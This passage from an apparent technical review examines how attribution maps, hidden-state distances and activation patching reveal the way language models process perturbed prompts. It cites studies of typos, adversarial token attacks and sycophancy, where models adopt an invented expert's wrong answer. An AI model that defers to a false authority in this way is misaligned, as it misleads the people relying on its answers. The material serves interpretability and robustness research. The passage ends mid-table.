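It also matters whether the edit changes the correct answer. If we swap "Pacific" and "Atlantic" in the question, "no" becomes correct, and a large change in the map may only mean that the model read the new question correctly. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) study how models cope with damaged prompts. They keep the correct answer the same by leaving the answer choices and the words that contain the answer untouched.

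Even a fixed logit difference can mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it can change because one answer's logit rose or because the other's fell, and that general damage to the model tends to push it towards zero. A drop from 4 to 1 could mean that the remark made "no" more likely, or that a garbled prompt made the model's predictions less certain overall. They recommend checking the log-probability of each answer separately. If both fell, probability has moved to other tokens, which the 98% check in the diabetes study guards against.

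### Normalising the maps

If both maps use the same target, their raw scores are in the same units, so the simplest option is to compare them without normalising. Dividing each map by its own total can make a word's score appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose "larger" scores 2 in both prompts, while the other scores add up to 2 in the clean prompt and 6 in the perturbed one. Its share of the total falls from 50% to 25%.

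If shares are needed, it is better to subtract the attributions before normalizing them. *Delta-Audit* (2025) does this when comparing two models on one input. It subtracts the attributions, takes absolute values and divides by their sum, so each feature gets a share of the total change. It separately reports the size of that total and how much of it comes from the ten most affected features. The same steps would work for two prompts and one model.

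Another option is to divide by the change in output. Chan and colleagues express the result of activation patching as a percentage recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{O_{\text{patched}} - O_{\text{perturbed}}}{O_{\text{clean}} - O_{\text{perturbed}}} \times 100$$

Dividing the effect of restoring a state by the drop the edit caused makes prompts with large and small effects comparable, but the ratio becomes unreliable when the edit barely changes the output. If restoring a state raises the target by 1, the recovery is 20% when the edit had lowered the target by 5, and 1,000% when the edit had lowered it by 0.1. Harmless edits have these tiny denominators, so raw effects are safer for comparing harmful and harmless edits.

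A common summary is the share of saliency on the altered words. If $E$ is the set of altered positions,

$$R^l = \frac{\sum_{i \in E} |A_i^l|}{\sum_i |A_i^l|}$$

This number means little without a baseline. If each word and punctuation mark in the perturbed ocean prompt is one token, the remark has 8 of the 23 tokens, so evenly spread saliency would give it 35%. A share of 40% is then unremarkable, and a neutral remark of the same length might get just as much.

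The share also becomes harder to interpret at deeper layers. A fall from 40% at the embeddings to 10% at layer 20 could mean that the model did not use the remark, or that it had already copied the information to a later position. With attribution patching, the altered words account for 100% of the total at the embeddings because no other embeddings differ, so only the way this share spreads over later layers is informative.

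### Controls for a sound study

A single pair of maps will nearly always differ somewhere, so the question is whether they differ more than they would after an edit that shouldn't matter. For the ocean prompt, a reasonable set of edits would be:

| Version | Example | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claim | "My teacher says the Atlantic is larger." | (the edit under study) |
| Neutral remark | "My teacher says the Atlantic is colder." | having a remark of this length |
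| Harmless paraphrase | "bigger" for "larger" in the question | normal variation with wording |
| Random edit of equal size | "My teacher says the Atlantic is seven." | any unexpected word in that place |
| True claim | "My teacher says the Pacific is larger." | any claim about size, true or false |

Paraphrasing the prompt shows how much the map changes with wording alone. If swapping "larger" for "bigger" doesn't change the answer but changes the map as much as the misleading claim does, the map isn't tracking the error. The faithfulness of the scores can also vary with a prompt's wording, so two maps may differ partly because one is less faithful than the other.

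Chan and colleagues used a gradient-guided attack to replace up to 5% of the tokens in each text and, as a control, put random tokens in the same positions. The attack raised GPT-2's average negative log-probability from 3.92 to 5.38, and the random tokens raised it to 4.81. About 60% of the increase therefore came from having out-of-place tokens in those positions, regardless of which tokens the attack chose. The attack did more harm than the random edits in all six models they tested.

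Some adversarial attacks shortlist replacement tokens by the product of the gradient and the change in embedding, which is the score attribution patching computes at the input. High scores on the altered tokens are then partly a result of this selection, and don't confirm anything about the model.

Studies should include both prompts whose answer survived the edit and prompts whose answer flipped, and compare them at the same strength of edit. Garg and Beck do this when predicting which damaged prompts a model will get wrong. More damage makes failure more likely, so a predictor that pooled all levels could succeed just by measuring the damage. Studies should also compare where in the prompt the attribution patching scores are concentrated, rather than how large they are, because the scores add up to roughly the change in the target and so tend to be larger on flipped prompts anyway.

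The estimates may also be less accurate for the flipped prompts. Garg and Beck compared first-order predictions from the clean state with the true effect of inserting the perturbed state at the last position. The error was much larger when the model failed than when it recovered, except at the first layer, where the two errors were nearly equal. The paper reports the ratio as about eight in one passage and about four in another. A difference between the two groups' maps could therefore come partly from approximation error.

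A finding should also be specific to the edit. Li and Subramani identified important attention heads and feed-forward blocks for six tasks, using 1,000 examples per task and testing on 200 others. Disabling a task's own components hurt performance more than disabling a random set of the same size and type. But with the path-averaged scores, disabling another task's components lowered accuracy nearly as much as disabling its own, with an average gap of only 0.7 percentage points. A layer that stands out for misleading claims might also stand out for typos and neutral remarks, so those edits need to be tested too.

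The comparison should average over many pairs of prompts, because any one pair may be unusual. Positive and negative scores can cancel, so Kramár and colleagues average absolute values. Noise alone makes that average greater than zero, so a control edit is even more important. It also makes sense to average scores by the word's role, such as the last word of the claim, rather than by position, because position 14 may hold a different kind of word in each prompt.

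For the statistical test, the independent unit is the prompt, not the token or the layer. Chan and colleagues had 2,304 measurements from 144 attention heads, 16 for each head, and averaged them by head for their main check instead of treating them as independent. For paired prompts, a simple test works as follows:

1. Choose one measure in advance, such as the attribution patching score on the claim's last word at a given layer.
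2. For each question, subtract the value for the control edit from the value for the misleading edit.
3. Average these differences over all questions.
4. Randomly flip the signs of the differences thousands of times, and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

If the two edits had the same effect, each difference between them would be equally likely to be positive or negative. An observed average difference that random sign flips rarely match is therefore evidence that their effects differ.

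Testing every cell in a map requires a correction for multiple comparisons. A map with 23 tokens and 32 layers has 736 cells, and at the usual 5% threshold about 37 would look significant by chance. Niranjan and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. But they apply it to the emotional tone of the model's replies after an intervention, not to the attribution maps they used to choose the layers.

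## What do token scores show when a prompt is changed?

Token scores usually change when a prompt does, but studies disagree about whether the altered words get higher scores. Of these studies, only the diabetes study by Liu and colleagues (September 2026) computes gradient × activation at inner layers, and its maps cover a single patient. The others score the input words or their embeddings, mostly with different formulas.

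*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) used integrated gradients to find out why models accept an expert's wrong answer. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly changed the formatting around a question. Two older studies tested smaller models. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma, 2024) added typos and other noise to texts, and Wu and colleagues reworded questions.

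| Study | Models | Score | Where | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | Gradient × activation | Layers 0, 29 and 79 | One patient, two prompts | Several tokens moved from HIGH towards LOW |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Five 8B models | Integrated gradients | Input embeddings | 25,650 prompts | The expert's text had a larger share of the attribution when the model accepted the wrong answer |
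| Qin and colleagues | 50 open-weight models | Effects of masking words | Input words | Two benchmarks, five formats | Most strong effects changed, even when the answer didn't |
| Marjanović and colleagues | Five small classifiers | Four gradient methods | Input embeddings | 2,863 texts | Scores didn't favour altered words |
| Wu and colleagues | Three models of 1.5B to 6B | Gradient × input, gradient norm | Input embeddings | 50 questions in each of two reworded datasets | Scores changed less when the model wrote out its reasoning |

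### A sentence about costs in a medical prompt

Whether a borderline patient should count as high-risk depends partly on how bad each kind of error would be. If missing a future case of diabetes is far worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to label more borderline patients high-risk. Liu and colleagues tested whether four open-weight models adjust their answers this way. They turned the records of 768 women in a public dataset into short descriptions and asked for a one-word answer, HIGH or LOW. Some prompts contained only the description, and others also stated how bad the two errors were relative to each other, at ratios from 20:1 to 1:20.

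The saliency maps compare two of these prompts for a single patient, a 50-year-old with six prior pregnancies, a plasma glucose of 148 and a body mass index of 33.6. The clean prompt doesn't mention costs, while the perturbed prompt states that a missed case and a false alarm cost the same. Both maps use the same target, the log-odds of HIGH over LOW.

At layer 0, the scores were scattered over the prompt, and the most influential tokens included "diabetes", "pregnancies", "plasma", "glucose", "148", "Hg" and "pedigree". At layer 29, different tokens stood out and the strength of the scores had changed. The map for layer 79 was nearly blank, as the architecture guarantees for any prompt. The two prompts produced similar patterns overall, but the added sentence moved the scores of several tokens, including "148" and "diabetes", from HIGH towards LOW. The paper shows the scores only as colours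 and doesn't specify the layer at which these scores moved.

The added sentence comes after the patient's details and before the final request, so the hidden states at "148" are the same in both prompts at every layer, and the change in its score must come from the gradient. The model therefore stored the same information about the glucose reading in both cases, but the answer depended on that information differently. The change at "diabetes" is harder to interpret because the word occurs in the instructions, the patient's details, the added sentence and the final request, and the paper doesn't identify which occurrence's score changed.

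A shift towards LOW fits the model's behaviour. Across all 768 patients, the sentence about equal costs lowered Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds of HIGH by a median of 1.125, which cuts the odds to about a third. The log-odds also fell in the three other models, by 0.25 to 0.375. This shift may be sensible. Without the sentence, Llama-3.1-70B answered HIGH for 93% of the patients who developed diabetes but also for 53% of those who didn't, as a classifier might if missed cases cost more than false alarms. Stating that the costs are equal should make HIGH answers less common.

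But the maps can't show that the sentence's meaning caused the shift. The sentence also puts 30 more words between the patient's details and the final request, and it mentions false positives for the first time. Either could change the gradient at "148". Testing a neutral sentence of the same length would have helped separate these explanations.

The study also found that a model's response to a change in the prompt can depend on how the change is worded. Raising the stated cost of a missed case from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm should push a model towards HIGH. In Llama-3.1-70B, it raised the log-odds of HIGH by an average of 0.71 with the original sentence and by 0.18 with one paraphrase, but lowered them by 0.14 with another. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording responded correctly both to higher costs for missed cases and to higher costs for false alarms. We may therefore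 learn little about one wording from a saliency map for another with the same meaning.

Liu and colleagues describe the maps as illustrative, not as a statistical test over patients, and acknowledge that their findings aren't causal. They are a little less careful in their discussion, where they describe a pattern "across all the patients", with scores spread over most tokens in early layers and more concentrated in intermediate ones, although the published maps show only one patient. Mapping both prompts for the whole dataset would take 1,536 forward and backward passes, a small addition to the roughly 138,000 combinations of patient, model and prompt in the rest of the study.

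### Wrong answers from an invented expert

Nguyen and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user or an authority even when this makes the answer wrong. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question, a short biography of at least one invented expert, and a claim that a particular wrong answer was correct. They used 285 questions, three wrong answers per question, six layouts and five models, for a total of 25,650 prompts. They counted a response as sycophantic if the model chose the expert's answer, and as resistant if it chose the correct one.

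They computed integrated gradients at the input embeddings, with the logit of the model's chosen letter as the target. They then calculated what share of the positive scores fell on the expert's biography and claim:

$$\text{authority share} = \frac{S_{\text{expert}}}{S_{\text{expert}} + S_{\text{question}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{expert}}$ is the sum of the positive token scores in the biography and claim, and $S_{\text{question}}$ is the same sum for the question and its options. The formula omits the rest of the prompt, such as the opening lines.

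The authority share was higher in sycophantic responses than in resistant ones in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and layout, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. The largest gap was 1.74 standard deviations, in Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct. In the two Llama-3.1 models, the gap never exceeded 0.47 standard deviations and was significant in only half the layouts.

However, the choice of target may have produced part of this pattern. The target is the expert's letter in a sycophantic response and the correct letter in a resistant one. A claim that the answer is A will naturally do more for the logit of A than for the logit of B. In this invented example, the claim has the same effects in two prompts, but the second question provides stronger evidence for the correct answer:

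| Prompt | Expert's letter: from the claim | Expert's letter: from the question | Correct letter: from the claim | Correct letter: from the question | Model's choice | Authority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | Expert's letter | 67% |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Correct letter | 0% |

The authority share drops from 67% to 0% even though the claim had the same effect both times. If the target were the difference between the two logits in every prompt, the claim would score 2 in both.

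The study also has no clean prompts, because every prompt contains a wrong claim. It compares responses to different questions, and models probably resist more often when a question is easy for them. The significance tests treat the 855 prompts in each combination as independent, although they come from only 285 questions. The results therefore show that the authority share is associated with sycophancy, but not how adding the expert changed the scores for a given question.

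Nguyen and colleagues also compared the claim with the expert's credentials. In four of the five models, the claim had a larger share of the expert's positive scores in sycophantic responses than in resistant ones, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed practically no difference. They conclude that models respond to the claim and not to the credentials. This is plausible and agrees with earlier work they cite, in which describing the user as an expert had a negligible effect. But the problem with the target applies here too, since the claim names the target letter only in sycophantic responses. Removing the biography and keeping the claim would be a more direct test.

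They then used the scores to design an intervention. For sycophantic responses, they replaced the five highest-scoring tokens with padding and recorded how the hidden state at the last position changed. They scaled the average change and added it to the model's hidden states at layer 24 or 28. This lowered the sycophancy rate in all 30 combinations, from 96% to 25% in the strongest case.

The intervention may have reduced sycophancy simply by stopping the models from answering the questions, in which case the result doesn't confirm that the scores had found the cause. In four of the five models, the lowest sycophancy rate after the intervention was between 24% and 25%. A model that chose among the four letters at random would match the expert 25% of the time, and so would one that always gave the same letter, if the correct answers were evenly spread. A model that ignored the expert and answered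 correctly would have a rate close to zero. Nguyen and colleagues don't report accuracy after the intervention, so they don't rule this explanation out. Their equations also add the effect of the high-scoring tokens instead of subtracting it, which should make sycophancy worse if those tokens cause it.

### Changes that leave the answer alone

A model can give the same answer to two prompts while depending on different words. Qin and colleagues looked for such cases with a method that uses neither gradients nor hidden states. They masked the words of a question and its answer options in every possible combination, reran the model each time, and recorded the log-odds of the correct answer. From these outputs they calculated interaction effects. The interaction effect of a set of words is the part of the output that appears only when all the words in the set are visible. For two words $a$ and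 $b$,

$$I_{ab} = v(ab) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

where $v$ is the log-odds with only the words in brackets visible. In the earlier example where the target was the product of the numbers held at "teacher" and "larger", the pair has an interaction effect of 6 and each word alone has none, whereas gradient × activation gives 6 to both words. The interaction effects, plus a constant, add up to the model's output, so the output can stay the same if changes in the individual effects cancel.

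Qin and colleagues ran their main experiments on 50 open-weight models and two multiple-choice benchmarks, using five prompt formats that differed in details such as "Answers" versus "ANSWERS". They called an effect stable if it kept its sign and its size neither more than doubled nor fell by more than half. When the answer changed between two formats, only about 3% to 7% of the strong effects were stable, and about half reversed their sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, most strong effects were unstable (60% to 80% in the individual cases they examined).

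One prompt was a question about which of four animals doesn't lay eggs. Changing its format barely changed the interaction between "lay" and "eggs", from 0.62 to 0.61, but reduced the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06.

Qin and colleagues take this instability as a sign that the models' inference is unreliable even when their answers are consistent. Some of the instability may come from how the effects are calculated. The effect of a set of $k$ words combines $2^k$ outputs, so small changes in the outputs can accumulate. If each output changed independently by about 0.1, the effect of two words would change by about 0.2 and the effect of ten words by about 3.2. This could help explain why interactions between many words were the least stable in the study. Nearly all of those outputs also come from prompts with missing words, and they may be less stable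 than outputs from prompts people write.

The models nevertheless differed in ways that arithmetic alone wouldn't explain. Interaction effects were generally more stable in larger models and instruction-tuned models, and less stable in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Adding even one worked example to the prompt made the effects noticeably more stable. The same patterns appeared when the researchers paraphrased or reordered instructions for open-ended tasks.

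Wu and colleagues had earlier found more stable scores, but their evidence is weaker. They tested GPT-J, GPT-Neo and GPT-2 XL on 50 coin-flip puzzles and 50 arithmetic problems. They chose the words that mattered for answering each question, then changed the sentence structure while keeping those words. When the prompts asked for an answer without reasoning, the average absolute scores of the chosen words often differed considerably between the original and reworded questions. With chain-of-thought prompts, the differences were much smaller, except for GPT-Neo on the coin-flip puzzles.

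Chain-of-thought prompts also made the scores smaller overall, which automatically shrinks the differences. If averages of 10 and 6 both fall to a tenth, the gap drops from 4 to 0.4, but the larger average is still 67% above the smaller. Smaller scores for the question are unsurprising, because the model can draw its final answer from the reasoning it has just written. Steadier scores were also not accompanied by correct answers, as no model solved more than 3 of the 50 arithmetic problems with either type of prompt or either wording.

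In the same study, Wu and colleagues also measured how much scores vary when the prompt stays the same. For five questions from each of four datasets, they sampled 20 responses to the same prompt and recalculated the scores. The scores differed between runs because the text the model had generated before its answer also differed, though they varied less with chain-of-thought prompts. A comparison of two prompts that relies on sampled responses therefore needs several responses to each. Otherwise, random variation in the generated text could look like an effect of the edit.

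### Do scores move onto the altered words?

In PromptRobust, Zhu and colleagues published gradient-norm maps of selected adversarial prompts and described the altered words as drawing attention away from the words that should have determined the answer. Marjanović and colleagues found no such general tendency. They fine-tuned five models of at most 350 million parameters to classify sentiment or detect hate speech, and altered the test texts in seven ways, including keyboard typos, synonyms, masked words and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols.

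Marjanović and colleagues scored the words of each altered text with four gradient-based methods, including gradient × input and integrated gradients. They then calculated the correlation between a word's score and whether they had altered that word. All the correlations were below 0.3 in absolute value, and no combination of model and method consistently gave altered words higher scores.

Both findings could be correct, because some edits add misleading information and others remove useful information. Added words, such as the claim that the Atlantic is larger, may well get large scores. But if a typo makes "awful" unreadable in a film review, the fragments that replace it may contribute very little, and the main change on the map is the loss of the score "awful" had. Most of the edits by Marjanović and colleagues remove information, so low scores on the altered words don't show that the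 alterations were harmless.

Zhu and colleagues also searched for edits that made the models fail. Marjanović and colleagues instead kept their altered texts whether or not the prediction changed. They chose which words to alter at random, by human judgements of importance, or by a gradient-based ranking. Altering the words that people considered important generally did the most harm. Altering words chosen by the gradient-based ranking did more harm than altering random words only when they altered very few words.

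With 5% of the words altered, the rest of the map generally stayed closer to the original after synonym swaps and keyboard typos than after leetspeak or masking. These figures may overstate how stable the maps are for short texts, because 5% of a text under 20 words is less than one word, and the procedure left such texts unchanged.

The choice of score is another likely source of disagreement. A gradient norm can be high on a typo that contributes nothing to the answer, because it measures only sensitivity. The four methods that Marjanović and colleagues compared gave somewhat different results. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the input, tended to give lower scores to leetspeak and to markers for unknown words. Gradient × input scores showed no clear relation to any type of noise.

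Choices made after computing the scores can matter just as much. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the authority share both with and without negative scores. In a larger set of 75 configurations, the share differed significantly between sycophantic and resistant responses in 31 when negative scores were included, and in 57 when only positive scores were used. They preferred the positive-only version partly because its denominator can't cancel to nearly zero, which is a good reason. But they also preferred it because it separated the responses more often, and choosing a measure for that reason makes the count of significant results less impressive.

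Closely related models can also produce very different saliency maps. The first token of the prompt had the highest score in 37% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 0.1% from Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct. When it ranked first, its score was typically 1.4 to 1.9 times the second-highest, and in one case 28 times. If a study included this token when calculating each token's share of the total score, the altered words could seem much less important in one model than in the other.

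The most stable method varied between models too. In tests by Marjanović and colleagues, integrated gradients produced the most stable maps for BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, while SmoothGrad was usually the most stable for GPT-2 and OPT. But SmoothGrad's maps for GPT-2 and OPT agreed poorly with human judgements even on unaltered text. A map may be stable only because it contains little information about the text.

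Finally, the studies select and combine examples differently. Zhu and colleagues showed individual cases in which an attack had succeeded, which can't establish how common the pattern is. Averages can hide a pattern that occurs in only some texts, and Marjanović and colleagues don't report separate correlations for texts whose predicted label changed. If the label changed in a fifth of the texts, and the average correlation was 0.6 in those texts and −0.1 in the rest, the overall average would be only 0.04.

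## At which layers does a changed prompt alter the computation?

A changed prompt first alters the embeddings, which causes every later difference, so the computation doesn't change at just one layer. Researchers have instead looked for the layers with the largest change in saliency, the largest difference between hidden states, or the largest effect when they put clean states back into the perturbed run. The layers where the hidden states differ most are often not the ones where restoring the clean states best recovers the answer.

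### Changes in saliency

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, compared gradient × activation on clean and adversarial texts to find out which parts of a model matter most for robustness. They wanted to know which parts to spare when compressing a model. The clean texts came from GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, and the perturbed texts from AdvGLUE++, which contains versions of the same texts altered by automated attacks that largely preserve the meaning. For each part $i$ of the model, they computed

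$$a_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i}\, h_i \right\rVert_2, \qquad \Delta_i = \left| a_i^{\text{clean}} - a_i^{\text{adv}} \right|$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $h_i$ is that part's output. They call this a layer-wise analysis, but their tables group the scores by type of component and not by depth. They can't show whether a change in the feed-forward blocks comes from layer 3 or layer 30.

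The table gives the changes for some components of LLaMA-2 7B when the model classifies the sentiment of a sentence, recognises duplicate questions, and decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Component | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.523 |
| Feed-forward, gate matrix | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.090 |
| Feed-forward, final matrix | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
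| Attention, key matrix | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| Attention, output matrix | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

The embeddings had the largest average change in all eight versions of LLaMA-2 that Asante and colleagues tested. But another component ranked higher in 5 of the 24 combinations of model and task, including duplicate questions in the table, so their conclusion that the embeddings are the most sensitive part on every task is not quite right. The averages also depend heavily on entailment, which accounts for 92% of the embeddings' total for the model in the table.

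Accuracy didn't fall more where saliency changed more. In the chat version of the 7B model, the embeddings' score changed by 0.721 on entailment, where the attacks lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, but by only 0.040 on duplicate questions, where accuracy fell by 34 points. One reason may be that $\Delta_i$ compares only the sizes of two scores. If a component supported the right answer on the clean text and opposed it equally strongly on the adversarial text, $\Delta_i$ would be zero. The study also has no harmless edits for comparison, so the embeddings might rank first for any change of wording.

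### A bound from the gradient and the distance

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, used gradients differently, to limit how much a rewording can change the answer. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let $g$ be the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability at $h_0$. To first order, the change in that log-probability is the attribution patching score, $g \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality), so

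$$\left| \log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0) \right| \;\lesssim\; \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

The bound is the gradient norm times the distance between the two states. The actual change reaches this bound only if the changed prompt moves the state exactly along the gradient, and otherwise it can be far smaller.

Liu and Chu measured both factors, the gradient norm and the distance, in 11 small open models, using 12 templates for multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient norm was higher in early layers than in late ones, while the distance rose from close to 0 to about 70. The product of the two rose with depth in every model. They conclude that the distance is the main reason for prompt sensitivity, because models push prompts with the same meaning apart instead of drawing them together.

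The derivation assumes that the two states are close enough for the first-order estimate to hold, which is hard to justify when the distance between them grows to 70. Without that assumption, the inequality can fail. If the output is $h^2$ and the state moves from 1 to 3, the output changes by 8, but the gradient times the distance is only $2 \times 2 = 4$. The product is therefore only a rough indicator of sensitivity.

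The falling gradient and the rising distance may also partly share a cause. Residual-stream states tend to get longer with depth, which can raise the distance and lower the gradient norm without any change in the model's behaviour. The product avoids this problem, but the distance alone doesn't. Liu and Chu contrast their models with an image classifier whose middle layers bring pictures of the same class closer together. They scaled the image vectors to length 1 before comparing them, which limits any distance to 2. They report a distance of 70 for the language models, so they can't have scaled those vectors the same way, and the comparison isn't fair.

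The rise in the product has another likely cause. Liu and Chu represent each prompt by a single state per layer, apparently the one at the final position. Two prompts that both end in "Answer:" have the same embedding there, so the bound starts at zero even if the model answers them differently. The distance then grows as attention moves information from the tokens that differ to the final position. A rising bound may therefore show when the difference reaches that position, not that late layers cause it.

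The bound was also higher, on average, for models that were more sensitive to the choice of template. But this held within families of two or three models each, which is very few for establishing a correlation.

In the paper's comparison of edits, typos usually moved the states further than changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, which in turn moved them further than paraphrases. Moving the instructions from the end of the prompt to the start had a larger effect than changing a few words at the end. The main text reports that edits that shift tokens out of place generally have a larger effect than replacing a word with a synonym, but the appendix reports the opposite, so it is unclear which is correct.

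### How far apart the hidden states are

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, measured the difference between hidden states by its angle, which removes the effect of length. They averaged the states over all token positions in each prompt and computed

$$\text{divergence}(l) = 1 - \cos\big(\bar h^{\,l}_{\text{clean}},\ \bar h^{\,l}_{\text{perturbed}}\big)$$

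A value of 0 means the two averages point in the same direction. Averaging makes it possible to compare prompts with different numbers of tokens.

The researchers perturbed grade-school arithmetic problems in six ways: typos, scanning errors, spacing, capitalization, speech-like spellings and homophones. In two of the five models, Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the divergence was large in the early layers and then shrank. In the other three, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it was small at first and grew with depth. The table shows how much of the divergence at the first measured layer had disappeared by the last.

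| Model | Homophones | The other five perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 57% | 35–60% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 21–39% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35% | 0–4% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 0–5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 0–5% |

Which layers diverge most depends on the model and, to some extent, on the edit. It depends much less on the task. In the two models that Labiosa and colleagues checked, the curves had nearly the same shape for arithmetic, general knowledge and a set of harder reasoning problems. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family diverged relatively more in their deeper layers. The average divergence in the deepest third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the shallowest third at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.9 times at 7 billion and 4.1 times at 14 billion.

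A larger divergence doesn't mean a worse outcome. For three other kinds of typo, the divergence at the last layer was four to five times as large in Llama-3-8B as in Phi-3.5. But Llama-3-8B still solved 87–90% of the problems it had solved before the edit, compared with only 60–72% for Phi-3.5.

Some of the shrinkage in Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B could come from the averaging. The state at the first position can be hundreds of times longer than the others and is often identical in both prompts. In a 100-token prompt with a first state of length 1,000 and other states of length 10, the first state contributes 10 to the average and the other 99 together contribute at most 9.9. The averages can look similar even when the other states differ. Repeating the measurement without the first position would show how much this matters.

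Chan and colleagues used a measure that compares the arrangement of the token states instead of their average. They treated the states at one layer as a table with a row for each token and a column for each entry, and subtracted each column's mean. If $X$ and $\tilde X$ are the resulting tables for the clean and perturbed texts, their centred kernel alignment is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top \tilde X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert \tilde X^\top \tilde X \rVert_F}$$

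where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 when the tables match apart from a rotation and a change of scale. They removed the five entries with the highest variance first, which reduces the influence of very large activations.

In GPT-2, shuffling a stretch of text left the states more similar to the clean ones than typos did, probably in part because shuffling doesn't change the number of tokens. Chan and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the states at each layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby states vary. Heavy character noise and typos lowered it in the early layers, whereas random tokens raised it the most. Two edits can therefore both move the states far from the clean ones while changing their intrinsic dimension in opposite directions, which suggests that plotting distance by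 layer misses much of what an edit does.

### When the predictions part

Hidden states can differ in ways that have no effect on the answer. The logit lens is a method for checking whether the difference has reached the model's prediction. It applies the unembedding, which normally reads only the final state, to the state at an inner layer:

$$p^l = \text{softmax}(W_U\, h^l)$$

The result estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $l$. The estimate is least reliable in early layers, because the model never learned to make those states readable in this way.

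In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) applied the logit lens to 677 pairs of arithmetic problems. The two problems in each pair differed only in the characters' names or in how numbers were written, such as "5 dollars" for "\$5". The answer flipped from right to wrong in 45% of pairs for Mistral-7B, 34% for Llama-3-8B and 29% for Qwen2.5-7B. For each pair, they found the first layer at which the clean and perturbed prompts had different top predictions.

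| Model | First differing layer, answer flipped | First differing layer, other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 9.1 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | 13.0 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 17.2 | 19.5 |

The predictions differed about two layers earlier when the answer flipped. All three gaps are statistically significant, but we can learn little from them about individual problems. If we picked one flipped pair and one other pair at random, the flipped pair would have the earlier layer only 54–61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

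Han and colleagues also tracked the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In Mistral-7B, it was about 1.7 times as large for flipped pairs as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the final layer. They describe this as a cascade that amplifies small differences. Some of this growth is unavoidable because they sorted the pairs by whether the model's output was still correct, and the final layer's prediction is that output.

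Amplification was measured as the share of layers after the first difference at which the divergence increased. In Mistral-7B this was 62% for flipped pairs and 55% for stable ones, and in Qwen2.5-7B it was 50% and 47%. The differences are real but small. Even in flipped pairs, the divergence did not increase at more than a third of these layers in Mistral-7B and at half of them in Qwen2.5-7B.

Labiosa and colleagues found a similar concentration in late layers with their cosine measure. In Phi-3.5, divergence at layers 0 to 14 barely distinguished the problems the model got wrong after the perturbation from those it still got right. The two groups differed most at layers 28 to 32, by roughly half a standard deviation for most perturbations and 0.9 for homophones. The distance an edit moves the early states is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will change the answer.

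### Where restoring clean states helps

Activation patching tests the effect of the differences directly. Labiosa and colleagues took problems that a model solved in the clean version but not the perturbed one. They replaced the perturbed states at one layer with the clean ones and counted how many problems the model then solved.

They first checked the procedure by patching every layer at once. This should restore nearly all the answers, so a low rate suggests that something is wrong with the patching. Phi-3.5 (100%) and Llama-3-8B (90%) met the required rate of 80%, but Qwen2.5-7B (67%), Mistral-7B (at most 65%) and Gemma-2-9B (60%) did not.

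In the two models that passed the check, patching in clean states worked best at early layers (layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and layer 1 in Llama-3-8B). A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, also passed, with 85%. Patching a single layer in that model restored 73% of the answers on average in the first third of the layers, 71% in the middle third and 42% in the last, although patching in random states also restored 21%.

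Liu and Chu found the opposite order. They replaced one prompt's state at a single layer with the state from a reworded prompt, and measured the remaining gap between the two log-probabilities. In Qwen1.5-4B, the gap was 2.49 without any replacement. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the model, 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters. Replacing the state at later layers also narrowed the gap more in the other ten models.

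The two results are compatible if the studies replaced states at different positions. Replacing the states at every position would have closed the gap in Liu and Chu's experiment completely, so they must have replaced only some of them, presumably just the final one. To see why this matters, suppose that the edit changes "colder" to "larger" in the teacher's remark, and that layer 10 of a 20-layer model copies the claim from that word to the final position, with nothing else carrying the claim.

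| | After layers 1–9 | After layers 10–20 |
|---|---|---|
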